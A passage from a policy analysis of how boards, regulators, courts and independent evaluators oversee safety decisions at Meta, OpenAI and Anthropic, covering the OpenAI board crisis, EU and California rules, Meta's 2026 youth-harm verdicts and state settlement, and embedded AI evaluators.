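The crisis is an imperfect test of safety oversight, because the outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Delaying one model would also threaten employees much less than losing their chief executive, so staff and investors might well accept it. Directors who explain a delay with specific test results are more likely to prevail than those who dismiss someone without giving details.

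Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School are more pessimistic. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would stop licensing the brand in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights and eventually spun off its ice cream business. Fried says OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left.

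He considers Anthropic's structure more workable because a supermajority of investors could end the trust, which should stop the trustees from going too far. He said this in June 2026, before Anthropic published its plans for the listing. This power reassures investors, but it is a serious drawback for safety because they are most likely to use it when a safety decision costs them the most.

TIME reported that in 2023 Anthropic's lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same crisis could not happen there. Anthropic's structure does differ, but the claim was too strong because its employees also own shares and can leave, and some could take their expertise to a competitor within weeks.

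### Proposed reforms

One proposal is a board safety committee with its own staff. A few analysts who work for the directors could read reviewers' objections, interview employees and commission outside tests. They would cost very little compared with a large company's spending on AI. Without them, the committee has to rely on the executives it supervises to explain their own decisions.

The usual objection to oversight by outside directors, that they lack time and expertise, is strong for ordinary launches but weaker for serious overrides. If Meta carries out 30,000 risk and compliance reviews a year and a director has 250 hours for the job, that leaves 30 seconds for each review. A committee could easily consider ten serious overrides a year. Its members don't need to be able to build an AI model to ask why the company dropped a test, provided somebody independent can tell them whether the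 answer makes sense.

Another reform would allow only the board to dismiss the head of safety. EU law already gives similar protection to the head of risk management at a bank. Such a rule would have required OpenAI's directors to examine the company's reasons before it dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, soon after she had objected to a launch. The chief executive could still cut the safety team's budget or exclude its head from meetings, so the board should also control the budget and guarantee access to those meetings. An incompetent head of safety would be harder to remove, but directors could still do it if they saw evidence of the incompetence.

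A company could instead set up a separate ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses who should sit on such a board, what resources it needs and whether its decisions should bind the company. The experience of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, shows the weakness of a board that can only advise. In 2022 most of its ethics board advised against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, but the company soon announced plans to develop them for use in schools. Nine of the twelve members resigned and Axon paused the project, but members can apply that kind of pressure only once.

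A company can give an oversight body binding powers, as Meta did when it agreed to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on whether individual posts should stay up. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, but the board can't stop it from launching a product. A binding ethics board would need a legal right to see launches in advance, written into the company's charter or a contract that executives couldn't cancel. It would also need a short list of subjects, or it would become a second board of directors with no responsibility for the business. For most companies, a strong committee of the existing board of directors would be simpler and probably just as effective.

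None of these reforms would restrain Zuckerberg much while he can replace the directors. Investors have therefore proposed giving every Meta share one vote, or making special voting rights expire after a fixed period. Anthropic's founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, but that could take decades to happen.

Founder control can sometimes help safety. Zuckerberg could accept a 5% fall in time spent on Facebook in 2018 without worrying that investors would remove him, while outside shareholders might have preferred the extra advertising revenue. Companies also have a financial argument for founder control. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, which found that technology companies listing with several classes of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three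 years. Those returns don't measure harm to users, though, and the link may exist because successful founders find it easier to demand extra votes.

A narrower limit would let Zuckerberg keep control of the business but give outside shareholders the right to elect the directors on a safety committee. He could still override a reviewer, but he would have to tell directors he couldn't dismiss. If the committee could also delay launches that posed severe risks, it would check his power without giving control of the company to investors who may care more about growth than he does. Zuckerberg would have to agree to this change, since he controls the vote that would approve it.

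## Regulators, courts and independent auditors

Regulators and courts can make a company accept duties that its controlling shareholder would never approve. Most of their rules leave launch decisions to the company but govern its safety reviews, including what staff must assess, who is responsible for the result and which outsiders may check it.

### Review duties for platforms

The most detailed rules apply only to Meta. In 2020, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion and accepted a 20-year order. Before launching a new or changed product, staff must assess its privacy risks in writing and explain why they rejected any safeguard that would have reduced those risks. A board committee of independent directors oversees this work. Mark Zuckerberg must regularly certify that the company is complying, and he could face criminal penalties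 for a knowingly false certification.

An outside assessor examines Meta's privacy programme every two years. The FTC must approve the assessor, who may not rely mainly on what managers say. An assessment under an earlier FTC order gave good reason for this restriction. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017, even though Facebook learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

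In 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found serious gaps in Meta's privacy programme. It proposed to bar Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order. Meta called this a political stunt and went to court. The proposal would have given an outsider something close to a veto over launches, but a gap in one team's paperwork could have held up every new product, including safety features.

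The FTC order is about privacy, so a reviewer could complete all the paperwork it requires for the option that lets strangers message teenagers and never ask how a groomer would use it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is broader. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to children, public health, elections and basic rights every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the people who run the service. Its head reports directly to the company's top management body and can't be removed without that body's approval, a protection few heads of safety have. But the compliance head checks whether the company obeys the DSA, and a feature can be harmful without breaking it.

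In the UK, Ofcom's codes ask each provider to name a senior person accountable to its top governing body for meeting its duties on illegal content. Naming one person could prevent what happened with Meta's chatbot standards, where everyone who signed could say they had approved only their own part. It helps less if that person has no say over launch dates and is there mainly to take the blame.

Enforcement was still at an early stage in 2026. In one of Ofcom's first fines under the Online Safety Act, the message board 4chan was fined £20,000 for refusing to hand over its risk assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) lists two sets of preliminary findings by the Commission against Meta. In April 2026 the Commission found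 that Facebook and Instagram had failed to keep out children under 13, and in July it found that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay were addictive. Meta can contest these findings before the Commission decides on a fine, which could be up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion at Meta's 2025 level.

### Review duties for AI developers

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so what was a voluntary promise is now a legal duty. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also covers incident reports and whistleblowers. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them. SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk and doesn't require an independent audit. A stricter bill, which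 California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required one. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Meta that takes in that much every three minutes.

The EU AI Act's code of practice, published in 2025, describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties. Developers that sign it promise to give regulators a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and in most cases to have outside evaluators test the model. They must also assign different people to own the risks, to monitor them and to give independent assurance, which is close to the three lines model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of the most capable models in August 2026.

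The European rules have already affected what companies review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion, but OpenAI (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks covered by the newer framework it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. Companies can't drop a risk as easily when it is on a regulator's list. However, manipulation isn't the same as persuasion, and the new document may lead to little extra testing.

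The US government has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By October 2026 the White House wanted AI companies to police themselves, according to the title of Koch's article on OpenAI's dismissed researchers. The best arguments for this policy are that officials know less than developers about how models fail, and that fifty sets of state rules would be costly to follow. But under self-regulation nobody outside the company has the power to object, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own limits as their models approached them.

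### What platform audits found

The DSA requires each very large platform to commission an independent audit every year and publish the report. Auditors rate compliance with each legal duty separately as positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the first round, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and FTI Consulting audited X. Both found that the platforms met some duties and fell short on others.

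The overall grade is not very informative, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that leaves a detail out of its advertising database can get the same overall grade as one that ignores serious risks to children. Readers have to go through the reports duty by duty, and the most important duties are the hardest to audit. An auditor can easily confirm that a complaint form exists, but it is much harder to judge whether a company's measures against grooming are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the DSA requires.

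Critics object that the platform chooses and pays its own auditor. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the few* (2021), before the law was final, that auditors could come to depend on a few very powerful clients. The DSA bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, and from selling the platform certain other services in the year before or after the audit. These rules remove some of the cruder conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

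The company also influences the audit's method by giving the auditor, before the audit starts, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Accountants have long-established standards for measuring profit, but there is no agreed standard for how much unwanted contact a teenager may receive, so the auditor can easily end up adopting the company's benchmark. If that benchmark is prevalence (the share of views that go to rule-breaking content), the audit will miss much of what teenagers reported in Arturo Béjar's survey.

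The Commission chose its own questions when it investigated Meta, which an auditor working from a company's benchmarks can't fully do. But such an investigation takes far longer than a yearly audit.

### New Mexico and Los Angeles

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the risks its platforms posed to young users. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

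In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase of the case without a jury. He ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance by contributing to a mental health crisis among teenagers and helping adults sexually exploit children. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). This brought the state's total to roughly $942 million, according to Fortune (2026). Meta said it would appeal, as it had with the verdict.

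The judge also overrode some of Meta's decisions. Meta must hide like counts from users under 18 unless a parent agrees to show them, limit those users to 90 hours a month, and keep its chatbots from having romantic conversations with them. It must disable all of an adult's accounts after one finding of child sexual exploitation. But PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline to introduce them.

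Biedscheid did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, although he agreed that they encourage compulsive use. He thought that restricting features the whole industry uses would put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage. It might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech and with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He concluded that limits on these features would have to come from lawmakers or the executive branch.

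The judge also refused the state's request for a child safety monitor, comparing Meta to a polluting factory. A monitor would normally check whether pollution stayed within a set limit. This one, he wrote, would also have chosen which pollutants to measure, decided how much of each was acceptable, and perhaps made the factory change its product. He preferred specific requirements and told the state to return to court if Meta broke them.

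The judge was right that a monitor needs clear standards, but someone must also check that they are met. For example, Meta must improve its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5% over the period of the order, and Meta reports that rate itself. The state can ask outside experts to review Meta's compliance, but they will learn little if they see only what Meta reports. The order handles research better, because university review boards, rather than Meta, will decide which researchers and projects qualify for access to Meta's data.

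A Los Angeles jury ruled against Meta and YouTube a day after the Santa Fe verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

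In June the Los Angeles judge denied a new trial and rejected the argument that Section 230 protected Google and Meta, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July. Kaley's lawyers had avoided Section 230 by targeting design features, such as autoplay, rather than the videos themselves. If higher courts accept this approach, product teams' design decisions will be much easier to challenge than they were in 2025.

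Meta has settled some of the cases that would have tested this next. It settled with the first school district due to go to trial, leaving about 1,200 others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that in October Meta settled the second Los Angeles case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant. These settlements compensate the plaintiffs, but as a result fewer of Meta's employees and documents appear in open court.

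### The settlement with the states

The largest case ended on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours of receiving it, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, and entered it as a court judgment the same day. Meta's figure of $18 billion includes a separate deal with Texas worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

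Several of the product changes reverse decisions that Meta's executives made against their own staff's advice. Instagram must hide like counts from teenagers by default and stop them from using cosmetic surgery filters. Teenagers also get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can relax. This is stricter than New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, which gives Meta a new reason to interest teenagers in long videos.

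Under their settlement, the states and Meta must agree on an independent auditor, whom Meta pays. According to PPC Land, the auditor can examine Meta's systems, internal messages and raw data, and can interview staff. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says the auditor may also take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material gap, Meta has 30 days to write a plan to correct it and 90 days to get the auditor's approval and start work. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

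This arrangement is much stronger than an ordinary company-commissioned audit because six attorneys general help choose the auditor and a court can enforce the terms, but it has several weaknesses.

Meta may withhold material covered by legal privilege, the rule that keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential, but it must describe what it withheld and why. This exception could matter a great deal because, according to two former Meta researchers, the company's lawyers helped decide what staff could study and write about children. Including a lawyer on an email doesn't automatically make it privileged, but the auditor may have to argue that point.

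The settlement bans Meta from misleading the public about how well its safety features work, but it doesn't let the auditor review Meta's compliance with this ban. Only a majority of a committee of six attorneys general can decide to enforce it. Excluding the ban from the audit is strange, given that the trial had just examined how Meta promoted Instagram's break reminder while hardly any teenagers used it.

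The auditor will publish a summary of each audit report, including its recommendations and whether Meta followed them. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit founded by former trust and safety staff, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the platform for themselves. How much parents learn will depend on whether the summaries include figures. The audits run for only five years, although most of Meta's obligations last ten.

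Béjar made a more basic criticism, that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *You only get like two hours of alcohol*). For example, the settlement presumes that Meta has complied with the rules on prompts that interrupt long sessions if it assesses the prompts, considers changing them and records its reasons. Meta could meet these conditions even if teenagers dismissed every prompt.

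Béjar had a higher opinion of the rules for checking users' ages, because they set targets and require independent testing. Within a year, an outside supplier's method may classify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. If Meta uses its own method, the first-year limits are 7% and 14%. An auditor can check these figures without relying on Meta's assessment of its own efforts. A similar target for unwanted sexual advances, measured by an independent survey of teenagers, would have answered much of Béjar's criticism.

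The settlement may also provide for less research than Meta's announcement suggests. Meta (2026) writes that the agreement will establish an independent research foundation, and that Meta will share data from consenting users with it. PPC Land found no mention of a foundation in the signed agreement or the judgment. Meta may well create one anyway, but if PPC Land is right, the states couldn't use this judgment to force it to.

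About $5 billion of the money and the strictest time limits depend on Meta's rivals. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits and age checks, through a settlement, a law or independently verified voluntary action, Meta must cut the daily limit to one hour per app and extend the night-time block from six hours to nine. The extra payments also depend on rivals paying comparable sums. According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers doubted this would happen but did not want to prolong the case "for a tweak".

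Meta's argument is reasonable, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram may open TikTok instead, in which case Meta loses advertising revenue and the teenager gains nothing. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival behaves recklessly. Meta's clause works in the opposite direction, since Meta must keep its basic limits for five years whatever its rivals do and tighten them if the others join. Meta would also owe the states more money in that case, so its public appeal to TikTok and YouTube to join is not purely self-serving.

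### Would the payments deter Meta?

Ortutay reports that Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day. The table compares this with the 2026 penalties, including October's separate New Mexico judgment over Facebook users' data.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
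| New Mexico child safety case | $942 million | 0.5% | under 2 days |
| Settlement with the states, per year | $1.71 billion | 0.85% | 3 days |
| Settlement with the states, in total | $17.1 billion | 8.5% | 31 days |
| New Mexico data judgment | $25 billion | 12% | 45 days |
| Maximum DSA fine | about $12 billion | 6% | 22 days |

Revenue somewhat overstates Meta's ability to pay, because the company also has costs. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* instead compares the yearly payment with profit and finds that it equals roughly ten days' worth. The advocacy group concludes that the penalty doesn't change Meta's calculation.

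Spreading the payments over ten years also makes them cheaper for Meta. The states are sure to receive only about $12.2 billion of the total, which is worth about $10 billion today if Meta can earn 5% a year on money it hasn't yet paid. Meta told investors to expect a charge of about that size.

Whether such a sum deters a company depends on how much it expects to gain and how likely it thinks a penalty is. Suppose a harmful feature earns $1 billion a year for seven years, and executives expect a 50% chance of having to pay $10 billion at the end. The expected penalty is $5 billion and the gain is $7 billion, so a company that cared only about money would keep the feature. If the chance of paying rose to 80%, the expected penalty would be $8 billion and the company would drop the feature. Nobody outside Meta knows the true figures for its youth features, but the chance of having to pay matters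 as much as the size of the settlement.

That chance has gone up, and the possible losses are hard to predict. The four states in the Oakland trial wanted about $200 billion, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). New Mexico, which refused to wait for the others, won roughly $440 per resident in its child safety case, while the settling states will get at most about $60 per resident. Meta may still get New Mexico's award reduced on appeal. A director who looks at the whole table would probably want to know which current features could lead to the next case, though the settlement alone might suggest that Meta can afford its mistakes.

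The required product changes may deter Meta more than the money. A two-hour limit reduces the engagement that gave Meta a reason to defend the features, and Meta can't pay to have the limit removed. But the limits come late, since Meta's researchers and executives were arguing about like counts and cosmetic filters in 2019 and 2020, and many of the teenagers they were arguing about are now adults.

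### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to give some outsiders access to their work before any court case. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, whom US regulators station at the largest banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its work: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

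| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Much of what an employee can see | Subjects agreed with OpenAI | Whatever the regulator considers relevant |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Generally none, as their reports are secret |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Rarely an issue, since nothing is published |
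| Power to order changes | None | None | The regulator can order changes and impose fines |
| Who can end the arrangement | Either side, since no law requires it | Either side, since no law requires it | Only the government |

Anthropic's comparison to bank examiners is fair on access but not on power, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners for reaching conclusions it dislikes, while an AI company can end or decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. The company will be most tempted to do so when the findings are worst. Dismissing a respected evaluator would attract a lot of attention, which gives METR some protection, but quietly narrowing the scope of its work would attract much less.

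AI evaluators have less reason than bank examiners to keep their findings secret. Bank regulators do so partly because bad news could start a run on the bank. AI companies have no equivalent problem, though they do have secrets that could help attackers. A sensible rule would let the company redact those secrets but require the evaluator to tell readers whenever a redaction affects the conclusions. METR did something similar in its report on the Hugging Face breach.

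One advantage of OpenAI's narrower arrangement is that four organisations with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot. But an evaluator with an agreed scope may never see a problem that nobody thought to include. Someone free to walk around and ask questions would have had a better chance of connecting the May warning before the Hugging Face breach with the later security investigation. Employees would also need to feel safe answering, which may be difficult at OpenAI after it dismissed a researcher who had dealt with METR.

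Banking also shows that access and legal power aren't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Audits, examiners or lawsuits

Public audit reports would be the easiest reform to extend, since the DSA already requires them. They let investors, parents and rival researchers compare companies, and they give internal reviewers something to cite when they argue with the product team. The main objections are capture and box-ticking. A regulator could reduce capture by choosing the auditors and paying them with money collected from the companies. The EU already charges large platforms a fee for supervision, so it would mostly need to raise it. To reduce box-ticking, auditors should test results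 as well as procedures. They could set up fake teenage accounts, as adversarial testers do, or repeat Béjar's survey with their own questions.

Government examiners could see more than auditors can, and they could order a company to act. Cost is a weak objection to placing examiners at the largest firms. A hundred examiners at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which Meta earns in about 80 minutes. The cost would be much harder to justify at a company with fifty employees, which is a reason to limit examiners to the biggest platforms and AI developers.

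Capture is harder to prevent. Examiners who spend years in one company's offices can come to see its problems as its managers do, and some will hope for a job there. Regulators can rotate them and make them wait before joining a firm they examined, though long waits would make it harder to hire people who know AI. On social media, an administration could also use examiners to pressure a platform over which opinions it allows. Examiners' powers should therefore cover matters such as adults' contact with children, but not which political posts people see.

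Liability doesn't require permanent staff or officials who can predict the next harmful feature. The public has also learned more about internal review from liability cases than from any audit so far, because courts can force a company to hand over its documents. But liability works slowly, does little about harms that victims can't trace to one company, and gives managers a reason to discourage written warnings.

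The FTC's order on Facebook partly removes the incentive to keep no record. Staff must record the safeguards they rejected and their reasons, so a missing record is itself a breach. Regulators could extend this duty from privacy to safety for the largest platforms and AI developers, and require companies to show the records to an auditor or examiner they didn't choose. Courts could then treat a company more leniently if it found a risk and acted on it, and more harshly if it overrode its reviewers without giving a reason. Managers would still be tempted to write a bland reason. But for the messaging option, somebody would have to sign an explanation of why teenagers didn't need a warning before opening a stranger's message, knowing that an outsider would read it that year.
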